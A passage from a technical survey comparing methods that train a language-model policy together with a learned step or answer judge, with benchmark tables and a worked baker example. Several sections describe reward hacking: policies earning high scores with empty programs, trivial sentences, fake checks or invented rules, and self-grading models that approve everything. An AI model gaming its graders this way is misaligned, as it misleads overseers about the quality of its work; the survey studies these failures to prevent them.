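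By default, the judge scores a batch before learning from it. Cui and colleagues tried updating the judge first and then rescoring the same batch with the new version. This made the judge more accurate at predicting outcomes but left the policy's training reward about the same. One likely reason is that the updated judge's scores had moved closer to the outcome labels, which the policy was already receiving directly, so they added little new information.

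### Repeating PRIME on other models

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, ran PRIME on four models and compared it with GRPO trained on outcomes alone. They also tested how well implicit judges find faulty steps, using ProcessBench. Its F₁ score combines accuracy at locating the first error with accuracy at recognising error-free solutions. The table averages F₁ over four problem sets and the policies' scores over five benchmarks. The "prefix judge" is their alternative to PRIME's judge.

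| Model | Step F₁, implicit judge | Step F₁, prefix judge | Policy, outcomes only | Policy, PRIME | Policy, GRPO with prefix judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

PRIME beat outcome rewards by less than a point on the two Qwen models and did slightly worse than them on the two Llama models. On the larger Llama model it ended at 9.2, down from 9.3 before reinforcement learning. PRIME's benefit may therefore depend on the starting model, and the main experiments by Cui and colleagues all used Qwen models. The comparison is imperfect because PRIME uses RLOO and the outcome-only runs used GRPO, but the gains are still well below those Cui and colleagues reported.

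The F₁ scores for the implicit judge provide some of the information missing from PRIME's accuracy curve. They come from judges trained on the starting policy's attempts, before any refresh. Those attempts also followed a fixed format with labelled actions such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY", which the ProcessBench solutions do not use. Some of the judges' weakness therefore comes from unfamiliar formatting rather than difficulty judging reasoning.

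Gao, Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the loss, which constrains only the total reward for a finished attempt, while reinforcement learning uses the individual token rewards. As the 1,390-token example illustrates, many ways of dividing the total among tokens fit the same outcome label, so the judge may reward formatting or other features that accompany correct answers. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis with a similar conclusion, that token-level implicit rewards can fit their training data as well as explicit judges do but often generalise poorly.

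The dependence on exact wording also affects how researchers test these judges. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) inserts blank lines between steps for most of the judges it trains, but not for the implicit judge, because the extra tokens would change the probabilities used to calculate its rewards.

A refresh limits this problem during training because the judge keeps being trained on the format the policy currently uses. But like any refresh on outcome labels, it corrects an overrated style only if that style leads to wrong answers.

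A similar limit applies to *Stop Summation*'s objection to adding up step scores. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), adding up imperfect scores compounds their errors and lets the policy exploit steps with spuriously high scores. *Stop Summation* instead gives every step up to the worst one the lowest score in the attempt, and later steps contribute nothing. PRIME still adds up its scores, but it trains the judge on the total, so the judge's next update penalizes a run of overrated tokens that ends in a wrong answer. If the answer is right, the same tokens gain reward.

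### Training on every prefix

The prefix judge keeps the ratio of two probabilities but trains it differently. Gao, Chen and colleagues take each prefix, which is an attempt up to some token, and divide its total reward by its length. They train this average against the final outcome at every position, which constrains every partial solution. The change in the unaveraged total from one token to the next then serves as a local reward.

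This design trains the judge to predict the chance of eventual success, as Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained judge did. Gao, Chen and colleagues note that a prefix labeled "correct" can contain wrong steps, so the baker's wrong subtraction still receives a positive label. The prefix judge nevertheless scored higher on ProcessBench with all four models, which suggests that outcome labels contain more information about errors than PRIME's loss extracts.

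Larger gains in error detection did not always come with larger gains in the policy. On Qwen3-8B, the prefix judge improved F₁ by only 3.4 points over the implicit judge, but the policy finished 1.9 points above PRIME, the largest such gain. On Qwen3-0.6B, F₁ improved by 13.7 points, but the policy finished only 1.1 points above PRIME.

A judge that is better at ranking finished answers can even be worse at locating errors. In another experiment, Gao, Chen and colleagues trained prefix judges that gave more weight to either early or late prefixes. On Qwen3-0.6B, emphasising late prefixes rather than early ones gave a higher average accuracy in choosing among finished answers to MATH problems (46.5% compared with 43.1%), but a lower F₁ in finding faulty steps (37.2 compared with 40.1). The smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. An accuracy curve like PRIME's could therefore rise while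 a judge became worse at locating errors.

A judge that predicts eventual success needs refreshing even if the policy has found no exploits, because the chance of success from a given prefix depends on which policy continues it. If the policy learns to notice and repair arithmetic slips, its chance of success after a slip rises, and an accurate judge must score the faulty prefix higher than before. A judge of soundness would have no reason to change its score for the slip. Updating a success predictor can therefore make its scores a worse guide to whether the steps are correct.

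Gao, Chen and colleagues refresh their judge on each new batch, as PRIME does, but they handle unbalanced outcomes differently. If a share μ of the attempts at a problem is correct, each correct attempt gets weight 1 − μ and each incorrect one gets weight μ. With three correct attempts out of four, the correct ones get 0.25 each and the incorrect one gets 0.75, so both groups have the same total weight. They also shift the judge's prediction by log[μ ÷ (1 − μ)], which concentrates learning on surprising results, such as a wrong answer to an easy problem.

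### Tasks without a simple right answer

PRIME's refresh takes little effort only if something can label the attempts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* points out that implicit judges still depend on true outcome labels, and an essay or a long research task has no answer key to supply them.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents by training the judge on comparisons between pairs of attempts at the same task, instead of on labels of right and wrong. The loss pushes the better attempt's total reward above the worse one's. The judge scores each whole action rather than each token. The reference is the policy that wrote the attempts, so it changes during training. Cui and colleagues had also tried a moving reference and got training rewards similar to those with the frozen one.

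PRIME's programming reward is the share of tests passed, so the paper on agents is too strict when it describes PRIME as applicable only to tasks with binary outcomes. Comparisons still suit tasks where people or programs can rank two attempts more easily than they can mark either one as correct. The refreshed judge then learns whatever standard produced the ranking, including its mistakes.

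## How are a policy and its judge trained together?

PRIME updates its judge alongside its policy, but that judge outputs only numbers and learns by fitting them to outcome labels. *RL Tango* (2025) describes Tango, a method in which the judge writes out its reasoning about each step and, like the policy, learns by reinforcement, with its own reward. The researchers expected this to improve the judge's reasoning and its handling of unfamiliar solutions.

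### Two models, two rewards

Tango's policy writes its solution in marked steps. The judge receives the problem, the solution and the number of steps. It writes a short analysis of each step ending in "correct" or "incorrect", and then gives a final verdict on the whole solution. Its reward is

(1 if the final verdict matches the answer check, otherwise 0) + 0.8 × format score.

The format score starts at 1 and drops for each broken rule, such as a missing analysis or a step count that differs from the solution's. The reward doesn't use step labels, as with the generative judge in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*.

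The policy receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For each of the solution's K steps, it also receives +1/K if the judge marks the step correct and −1/K if not. The step rewards for a fully approved solution therefore add up to 1, regardless of how many steps it has.

The training procedure then turns both kinds of reward into advantages. With GRPO, it normalises the answer rewards within the group, and it pools, normalises and sums the step rewards as *DeepSeekMath* does. The policy learns from a weighted mixture:

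advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage.

### The baker's solution under Tango

The baker's solution from the first section has four steps, so each is worth plus or minus 0.25. Suppose the judge catches the slip in step 3 but accepts step 4, which follows from step 3. Suppose also that the policy wrote five attempts of four steps each. The judge approved 15 of the 20 steps, and three attempts, including this one, reached the right answer. The outcome advantage is then about 0.82 for every token of the baker's solution. With α at its starting value of 0.1, the results for each step are as follows.

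| Step | Step reward | Normalised | Step advantage | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three trays make 24 rolls | +0.25 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 2. Two bags hold 10 | +0.25 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0.68 |
| 3. 24 − 10 = 15 | −0.25 | −1.73 | −1.15 | 0.62 |
| 4. 15 rolls fill 7 boxes | +0.25 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The false subtraction gets the lowest advantage of the four, but it is still positive, so the update makes that line more likely. In this example, α would have to exceed about 0.41 for the judge's score for that line to outweigh the reward for the correct answer.

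When all five attempts fail, as happened in nearly every group in *Reward Under Attack*, every outcome advantage is zero. The step scores are then the only training signal, so the answer check can't offset the judge's mistakes.

Tango divides step rewards by K so that the policy has no incentive to write more or fewer steps, but normalising the pooled rewards partly undoes this. If the judge fully approves two attempts, one written as a single step and the other as four, their five step rewards (one of 1 and four of 0.25) have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The first token then gets a step advantage of +2 in the one-step attempt and −2 in the four-step attempt, although both attempts earned the same total. *Stop Summation* found that a bias of this kind pushed a policy into writing one very long step. In Tango, the low weight on step scores limits the effect.

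### Keeping the two models together

The policy in the main experiments was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions to 113,000 problems. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics but can read longer texts. The researchers first trained the judge alone for 40 steps, so that it learned the format and reached a reasonable accuracy before it influenced the policy. They then made three policy updates for every judge update, compared with one in PRIME.

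With GRPO, α decays exponentially from 0.1 to 0.001. This decay was meant to let step scores guide early exploration and to reduce the risk of reward hacking later. By the end of the schedule, the combined advantages of the baker's four steps would differ by less than 0.002.

The judge's training also needed a correction, because most of the policy's early attempts are wrong and a judge can earn nearly all of its reward by always answering "incorrect". The researchers saw their judge settle into doing this. They now scale the judge's advantage for each solution by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind, correct or incorrect. If 64 of 256 attempts are correct, each correct attempt counts about 1.7 times as much as an incorrect one. The incorrect attempts together still have about 1.7 times as much influence as the correct ones, down from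 3 times without the scaling.

### What the policy and the judge gained

After 200 policy updates, Tango averaged 46.1 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0 for GRPO with outcome rewards alone and 25.8 for the model before reinforcement learning. Gains were similar with RLOO and REINFORCE++. On four benchmarks outside mathematics (logic, code, common sense and tables), the average rose from 57.6 to 61.1.

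The paper highlights AIME 2025, where accuracy doubled from 10% to 20%, but that is a gain of three problems out of 30, with one attempt at each. The rise from 74.6% to 81.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, is better evidence because it is a gain of 34 problems.

Tango matched the accuracy of GRPO after 60 policy updates instead of 200. A judge that writes out its reasoning takes a lot of computing, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *STRIDE* that training on eight GPUs took 40 hours for Tango and 32 for GRPO. When they gave GRPO 40 hours, its MATH-500 score hardly changed (74.4 with more updates, 75.2 with larger batches), so extra computing does not seem to explain Tango's gain.

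The choice of model matters more. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 33.5 in mathematics with Tango and 32.3 with GRPO. They report a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs for the Qwen policy, so the 1.2-point gap on Llama could easily be chance. In tests by Gao, Chen and colleagues, PRIME's advantage also disappeared on Llama models.

The Tango researchers used ProcessBench to test how well the judge itself finds faulty steps. Skywork-PRM-7B in the table is the larger of the two Skywork judges that Tiwari and colleagues attacked.

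| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Tango's judge | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted | 74.9 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 52.7 |

Tango's judge has the best average among models of its size, but only by 1.8 points, and it is well behind Skywork's on the two easier sets. A much larger general model with a suitable prompt beats both on average. Still, a score of 43.9 without any step labels is far above the 32.6 of a comparable untrained judge, so the training must have taught it something about steps. (The comparison is approximate, because Tango's judge started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B rather than the instruction-tuned one.)

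In an example from the paper, the judge grades the policy's 17-step solution to a problem about how many integers n make a certain expression in log n a real number. The policy's answer is 1,000, but the correct count is 901. The first real error is in step 12, which gets the sign of a fraction wrong. The judge confuses n with log n and so rejects step 11, which merely lists intervals for log n. It then correctly identifies sign errors in steps 14 and 15. ProcessBench would count this as a miss because the judge put the first error one step too early, but Tango's reward would count it as a success, provided the final verdict was "incorrect".

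### A task with true step labels

The mathematics data have no step labels, so the researchers could not track how accurately the judge graded steps during training. They therefore built a simpler task in which the policy takes the last letter of each word in a list and joins the letters together. Step n handles the nth word, so a program can label every step as right or wrong. The policy and the judge were both Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the researchers used the step labels only for evaluation.

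When the policy and judge were trained together, the judge's F₁ rose steadily on both steps and final answers, and the policy reached the highest accuracy of any version. When the researchers kept the policy fixed and trained only the judge, the judge improved at first and then levelled off. They conclude that a judge needs the varied solutions that an improving policy produces.

With a frozen judge, the policy made no progress for the first 20 training steps. It started to improve as the weight on the judge's step scores decreased, but finished below a policy trained with no judge. The frozen judge clearly did harm, but it was inaccurate from the start rather than stale. It had received only a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, mainly to learn the output format. The experiment therefore compares a barely trained judge with one that keeps learning. Measuring the effect of staleness would require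 training a judge well before freezing it.

Last-letter problems are also unusually well suited to a judge that learns from final answers. Each step supplies one letter of the answer, so almost any faulty step makes the answer wrong. Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, like the baker's, are rare.

### Does Tango resist reward hacking?

*RL Tango* claims that its judge is harder to exploit than PRIME's, partly because it samples its verdicts, so it may mark the same step "correct" one time and "incorrect" the next. PRIME's judge always gives the same text the same score.

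Randomness of this kind offers limited protection because it adds noise to the reward without reducing its bias, and reinforcement learning responds to average reward over many attempts. If the judge approves some type of bad step 80% of the time, that step earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of the full step reward on average, and the policy will learn to produce it.

The experiments can't settle the matter, because the policy had little to gain from fooling the judge. Step scores began with a tenth of the weight and ended with a thousandth, and the answer reward stayed in place throughout. Even a seriously flawed judge might have done no visible damage under that schedule. Zhao, Cao and Hu's film-editing agent, for instance, did well with a fading weight although nobody updated its judge. A test of Tango's claim would hold the step-score weight α constant, or remove the answer reward, and compare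 a good frozen judge with an updated one, but the paper reports no such runs. Its results support joint training as a way to get useful early guidance from a judge that starts out weak, but they don't show that joint training closes exploits.

### Judging slices against a reference

A later system gives the judge much more influence. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, started from two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. Their judge, which they call the discriminator, doesn't grade the whole chain of reasoning at once. A program cuts the text at line breaks and similar markers, then joins neighbouring pieces until a new line of thought begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens. The judge writes a brief analysis of each slice, answers yes or no on whether it is sound, and adds a short justification. The policy's reward is

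answer reward + share of slices marked sound.

Both parts of the reward have equal weight, so an attempt with a wrong answer and every slice approved earns 1, the same as an attempt with a right answer and no slice approved. Every token in the attempt receives the same reward, so a faulty slice lowers the score of the sound slices as much as its own. Liu and colleagues list this averaging among their method's limitations.

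The judge also has two rewards. The first comes from generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one model produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Here the "real" examples are slices of reasoning by the full DeepSeek-R1 model. The judge sees equal numbers of reference slices and policy slices, and its reward is

average of log D(reference slice) + average of log(1 − D(policy slice)),

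where D is the probability it gives that a slice comes from the reference. The second reward, with half the weight, measures how well its slice scores agree with the final answer. If the answer is right, agreement means approving every slice, including one that contains "24 − 10 = 15".

The adversarial reward doesn't depend on soundness either, because it favours rejecting anything the policy wrote, even a valid slice. The judge can learn about errors this way only to the extent that the policy makes more of them than DeepSeek-R1 does, and it can learn about style just as easily. Liu and colleagues showed this in a separate experiment, in which they trained a judge to tell Google Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's and then used it to train a policy. Ten students who had studied the two styles could tell the policy's slices from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before the policy was trained and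 55.9% afterwards, which is not far above chance. The researchers present this as a useful way to copy a teacher's style of reasoning, and it may be, but it also means that a policy can raise its score by sounding like the reference.

Joint training did improve accuracy. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, whose judge had 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
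|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Answer reward only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With a fixed, untuned judge | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a fixed judge tuned to grade slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| With an updated judge, answer agreement only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| With an updated judge, adversarial reward only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| With an updated judge, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.3 points on AIME 2024 is measured from the starting model. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is 5.0 points, and a fixed judge accounts for 2.3 of those. That judge had learned to grade slices by training on verdicts from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, for a tenth of the training data. This probably explains why freezing it did no harm, even though freezing an untrained judge held back the policy in the last-letter task.

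Updating the judge added the other 2.7 points. Updating it only for agreement with final answers, the closest equivalent to Tango, added 0.8. Most of the benefit of updating came with the adversarial reward, whose information about good reasoning comes from DeepSeek-R1's texts rather than outcome labels. The results are less clear on whether updating stopped the policy from exploiting the judge. The policy trained against the fixed judge still finished above the one trained on answers alone, so any exploits it found did not cancel the benefit of using a judge.

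One of the paper's experiments does remove the answer reward. The policy stopped after three slices, before reaching an answer, and learned only from the judge's scores. It reached 57.7 on AIME 2024 in 6 hours of training, while ordinary reinforcement learning took 16 hours to reach 56.3. This is better evidence of robustness than anything in Tango's experiments, because only the judge could keep the policy from earning high scores for bad reasoning. But the policy was already strong, the training was short, and three slices leave little room for exploits that build up over a long solution.

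Slice length had a large effect. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was between 61.0 and 61.5 for slices of 320 to 800 tokens, but fell to 57.4 at 160 tokens and 56.5 at 1,120. According to Liu and colleagues, very short slices often contain no explicit error and very long ones nearly always contain some flaw, so in both cases the judge gets too little variety to learn from. Cutting the text into fixed-length windows, regardless of where a thought ends, gave 58.7. Limiting the judge to 128 tokens per slice cut training time from 43 hours to 19 without loss of accuracy.

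Some of the published verdicts suggest that the judge applies a strict standard of soundness. In one slice, the policy guesses at a pattern in a sequence, then points out that some values don't fit. The judge rejects the slice as not rigorous. In another, the policy reaches a conclusion without checking a count, then proposes to check it, and the judge rejects the slice for the missing check. A policy trained on such verdicts might stop writing out tentative ideas, whether or not stopping helped it solve problems.

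### Using the criticism without the score

Zhang and colleagues object to the step reward itself, arguing that a judge's step scores are hard to align with the true outcome and so destabilise the policy's training. A score also discards most of the judge's findings. Suppose a policy solving 2x + 5 = 13 either writes 2x = 13 + 5 or jumps straight to x = 3. Both steps are wrong and might get the same low score, but a written comment would distinguish the wrong sign in the first from the skipped algebra in the second.

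They support this by arguing from information theory that a reward of either 0 or 1 can carry at most one bit. That is true of a single verdict, but Tango's policy receives a verdict on every step, so a ten-step solution can yield up to ten bits. The practical point still holds, since even ten verdicts don't specify what the policy should write instead.

Their method, STRIDE, trains the judge much as Tango does but never turns its verdicts into rewards. It repeats a cycle with three kinds of update:

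1. Nine policy updates use GRPO with the answer reward alone.
2. Three judge updates, spread among these, reward the judge for predicting whether the answer is right.
3. One policy update uses the judge's comments to restart failed attempts.

For the restarts, STRIDE selects problems that the policy failed on every attempt and where the judge correctly rejected the solution. It restarts from the first step the judge marked as faulty and from every earlier step.

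In the version of the baker's problem with boxes of five, the slip in step 3 makes the final answer wrong. If the judge flags step 3, the policy gets three new starting points. In one, it is given the first two steps, the judge's criticism of step 3 and an instruction to correct the mistake. In the others, it continues from step 1 or starts over. The earlier starts are included because the judge may have flagged the wrong step, or an earlier step may have caused the mistake. GRPO then compares several continuations from each starting point and rewards only those that reach the right answer. If the judge's criticism is nonsense and every continuation fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change.

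This removes the usual route to reward hacking, since the policy is not rewarded for a favorable judgment. The judge's mistakes mostly waste computation. But STRIDE will reward a continuation that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that the design guarantees harmless improvement is too strong. With boxes of two, the baker's original solution counts as a success, so STRIDE never restarts it or uses the judge's comment on step 3.

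STRIDE averaged 51.1 on the five mathematics benchmarks with the Qwen policy, while Tango averaged 46.1. With the Llama policy, STRIDE averaged 36.0 and Tango 33.5. The two methods' judges predicted outcomes about equally well throughout training, so the difference seems to come from how each method uses its judge. An ablation on MATH-500 separates the effects of the components.

| Version | MATH-500 |
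|---|---|
| GRPO, answer reward only | 74.6 |
| Restart at the flagged step, no comments | 74.8 |
| Restart at the flagged step, with comments | 78.5 |
| Restart at every step up to the flagged one, no comments | 79.1 |
| Restart at every step up to the flagged one, with comments (STRIDE) | 84.6 |
| STRIDE with step rewards added | 82.6 |

Giving the policy more places to restart produces nearly half of the improvement, even without written comments. Without comments, the judge contributes little beyond deciding where to stop. Adding the comments raises the improvement by another 5.5 points.

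The last row is the most direct evidence for the objection to step rewards. Adding them back lowered the score by 2 points, or ten problems, and reduced the success rate of restarts from 6.8% to 5.2% on problems the policy had previously failed to solve. This result comes from one benchmark and one policy. It is also compatible with Tango's results, because step scores can be better than no judge and still be worse than a more informative use of the same judge.

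Zhang and colleagues also froze the judge at different points in its training. The policy did better the later they froze the judge, and best when they never froze it. With an untrained judge, the policy scored 75.2, slightly above GRPO's 74.6. An untrained judge had made the policy worse in Tango's last-letter task, so a bad judge appears to do less harm in STRIDE, although the tasks and models are different. To measure the judge's progress, they had GPT-5 grade its comments. The share that identified the right error rose from 0.08 to 0.68, and the share that GPT-5 rated helpful rose from 0.12 to 0.75. Those figures depend on GPT-5's reliability as a grader. The judge also began as a base model that still had to learn the output format, which may account for part of the rise.

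### Training on the model's own votes

The largest reported difference between a frozen and an updated judge comes from *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on problems without reference answers. The usual method samples many attempts at each problem, takes the most common answer as the label and rewards the attempts that agree with it. This fails on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong.

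In their method, one model acts as both policy and judge. It votes with 64 attempts per problem, and the share that agrees on the leading answer determines what happens next:

- If at least 60% agree, the leading answer becomes the label for both roles, so the judge trains on problems the policy has probably solved.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the judge checks the five most common answers eight times each. Among those it accepts more than half the time, the one with the most votes becomes the label. If it accepts none, the method skips the problem.
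- In between, the leading answer becomes the label and the judge plays no part.

The judge's reward penalises accepting a wrong answer more heavily than rejecting a right one, with "wrong" and "right" defined by these same labels.

Li and colleagues compared this method with a version whose judge stayed frozen, using Qwen3-4B-Base. On AIME 2025, the model trained with the updated judge solved 18.2% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 9.8% for the model trained with the frozen judge. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded was 47.0% with updating and 28.8% without. Before any training, the model had scored 7.8% and 31.6% on these measures, so training with a frozen judge raised the first score only slightly and lowered the second. The frozen judge's error rate rose above 0.35 as the policy changed, while the updated judge's fell to a negligible level.

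One would expect a judge's error rate to rise as it goes out of date, and the harm to the policy was much larger than in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*. In Li and colleagues' method, the judge chooses the labels on hard problems, so its mistakes directly affect the answer reward. This explains the larger harm and has little to do with steps. Tango and STRIDE have a separate answer check that remains correct whatever the judge does.

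This judge also grades only answers, not the reasoning behind them. It receives the problem and a proposed answer, substitutes the answer into the problem and checks for a contradiction. For example, it would receive "7 boxes" but not the subtraction that produced it. The comparison is therefore evidence about updating a judge of answers. Its labels are the model's own guesses, about 70% of which were correct by the end of training. When the policy and the judge make the same mistake, the votes and the verdicts can agree on a wrong answer, and further updates will reinforce it.

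## How does joint training break down?

A policy and a judge that train together can settle into a state where the rewards look good but the work is bad, and further updates change nothing. Most known cases come from systems that grade whole solutions or checklist items rather than reasoning steps, and some apply to step judges better than others.

### Scores that stay in the middle

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to judge them. The judge reads two programs for the same problem and gives each a score v between 0 and 1. The correct score y is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. An obvious reward is 1 − |v − y|, which rises as v approaches y. Singh and colleagues warn that a judge given only this reward learns to give every program a safe score of about 0.5.

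A judge that always gives a score of 0.5 is guaranteed a reward of 0.5. If it has any information about whether a program passes, it would get a slightly higher reward on average by choosing 0 or 1. For example, if it is 60% sure that a program passes, a score of 1 earns 0.6 on average. But once every sampled score is 0.5, every reward is the same, so all the advantages are zero and training can't move the judge toward the better option. The policy is unaffected because its reward comes from the tests. In the logs, the judge's reward would stay near 0.5 with almost no spread.

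Singh and colleagues' remedy is a threshold. For each program, the judge now earns

1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

The judge receives a reward only if it scores a passing program at least 0.8 or a failing program at most 0.2. A score of 0.5 always receives zero, so the judge has no incentive to give intermediate scores when it is uncertain. Its scores are therefore a poor measure of its confidence.

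A judge that gives each step a number can hedge with a middle score, unlike a judge such as Tango's, which can only write "correct" or "incorrect". Hedging is probably more likely when scoring steps because a final answer reveals so little about any single step. The threshold would not transfer well to step scores without step labels, because with outcome labels it would reward the judge for near-certainty that the baker's "24 − 10 = 15" is right.

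### Solutions that are easy to judge

Singh and colleagues describe a second collapse, in which the policy starts writing empty or trivially wrong programs. If both programs in a pair are wrong, the judge should score both near 0, and empty programs are the easiest to score correctly. The policy and the judge share one set of parameters and are trained to maximize the sum of their rewards. Empty programs raise that sum by increasing the judge's reward, even though the policy earns nothing for them.

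The judge's reward directly updates only the text of its verdicts, so the slide probably depends on side effects of those updates on how the policy writes programs. On a problem where every attempt fails, an honest attempt earns no more reward than an empty one, so the policy's own reward does not counteract these side effects. Once all programs fail, the policy gets no signal and the judge keeps earning nearly the maximum reward, so the failure persists. The signs would be shrinking programs and a falling pass rate while the judge's reward rises.

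The fix is to train the judge only on pairs that include at least one correct program, so a problem with only failed programs adds nothing to its reward. The drawback is that the judge never trains on pairs of wrong programs, which are common on hard problems.

This loop requires shared parameters, so two separate models such as Tango's should avoid it. A policy rewarded with step scores can still reach a similar outcome without the loop. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment with a fixed judge, the policy earned full marks for one introductory sentence with no mathematics. The pairing rule would not have helped in that case, because the policy was exploiting its own reward rather than the judge's.

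### A judge that approves everything

The opposite of a hesitant judge is one that says yes to every question. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on instructions that contain several requirements. Another model turns each instruction into a checklist. The policy then judges its own responses against the checklist, and its reward is the share of items it marks as satisfied.

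Write R_θ(y) for the grade that a model with parameters θ gives to a response y, and π_θ for the same model as a writer. The gradient of the average grade has two parts:

∇ E[R_θ(y)] = E[R_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)].

The first part makes well-graded responses more likely. The second changes the grades themselves, and the easiest way to raise them is to say yes more often. Both raise the reward, so training does not favor better writing over softer grading. Dash and colleagues name this shared objective as one cause of the collapse. They name shared bias as the other, because the responses the model produces most easily are also the ones it is most likely to overrate. Once every item gets a yes, all responses earn the same reward, so the policy has no signal to learn from.

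The measured reward therefore rises while performance falls. On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, accuracy dropped from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. A related run helps separate the effects of shared bias and the shared objective. Dash and colleagues used the initial model as a separate judge, which shared the policy's initial biases but not its updates. After 200 steps, the trained policy scored 73.83%, almost exactly where it began. Shared bias seems to have made the judge useless, and the shared objective probably caused most of the drop in accuracy, although the runs differ in length.

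Their remedy has three parts:

- The judge votes several times on each item, which reduces noise.
- It also trains on examples with known labels and on replayed responses from the policy. A replayed item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes said yes and as unsatisfied if at most 37.5% did. Items in between are left out.
- A penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on items that received at least one yes in a response that failed overall.

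| Version, after 100 training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| With replayed responses, 3 votes | 76.27 |
| With replayed responses, 8 votes | 77.02 |

The best version gains 3.1 points over the starting model. These runs lasted only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the run that collapsed, so they show that training starts out stable but not that it stays stable. With a separate 20-billion-parameter judge and none of these techniques, the policy reached 84.20 after 500 steps.

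Sharing parameters does not always make joint training break down. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) also used one model for both roles, but its judge compares the policy's answer with an expert's and is rewarded for identifying the expert's, so leniency lowers its reward. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 41.3% with one shared model and 39.4% with two separate models, though a gap that small could be chance.

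The same collapse would occur in a model that rewards itself for the share of its own steps it marks as sound, because steps play the same role as checklist items. Checking final answers would reveal only some of the leniency. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the harm from such leniency by training a policy against a deliberately lenient step judge while tracking the true reward with an exact one. After 150 training steps, the lenient judge's score was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact judge's scores instead raised the true reward to 0.871.

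### A judge that rejects everything

Tango's judge once ended up answering "incorrect" every time, and Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, found a more destructive version of this failure. They trained one model to solve problems, check its solutions and revise any it rejected, using its own majority votes in place of reference answers. In a baseline built from existing methods, the judge came to accept almost none of the correct answers and reject almost all of the wrong ones. Accuracy after revision dropped from about 45% to nearly zero, and then the accuracy of first attempts collapsed too.

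Pan and colleagues blame the training examples. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong ones vary widely, so the judge learned far more about what to reject. Wrongly rejecting an answer did more harm here than in Tango because it triggered a rewrite of a correct answer. Someone tracking only the judge's overall accuracy could miss the problem when most attempts are wrong, but it shows immediately in separate recall figures for correct and wrong answers.

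Their own method gives the judge equal numbers of majority answers and rare ones. It also replaces the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO with GRPO, so the balancing may not account for all of the improvement. Balancing is harder when the judge grades individual steps. A solution with a wrong answer may contain nine sound steps and one faulty one, so an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions can still contain very few faulty steps.

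Pan and colleagues also found that when the judge didn't reason before answering, its output shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 training steps. It ended up giving only bare statements such as "The answer is correct", and became less accurate. Tango's format score guards against this by requiring an analysis of every step.

### Lag, forgetting and cycling

A judge can also fail if its updates always lag one step behind the policy. Suppose the baker packs her rolls in boxes of five, so that the false subtraction leads to a wrong answer. The policy can hide the error in two ways: by adding a false check ("counting again confirms 15") or by citing an invented packing rule. Either trick scores 0.9 with a judge that doesn't recognise it and 0.1 with one that does. Honest work scores 0.6 on average. After each batch, the developer retrains the judge with correct labels, and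 after one round it can recognise whatever trick the batch contained.

| Batch | Judge remembers only the last batch | Judge remembers every batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False check, 0.9 | False check, 0.9 |
| 2 | Invented rule, 0.9 | Invented rule, 0.9 |
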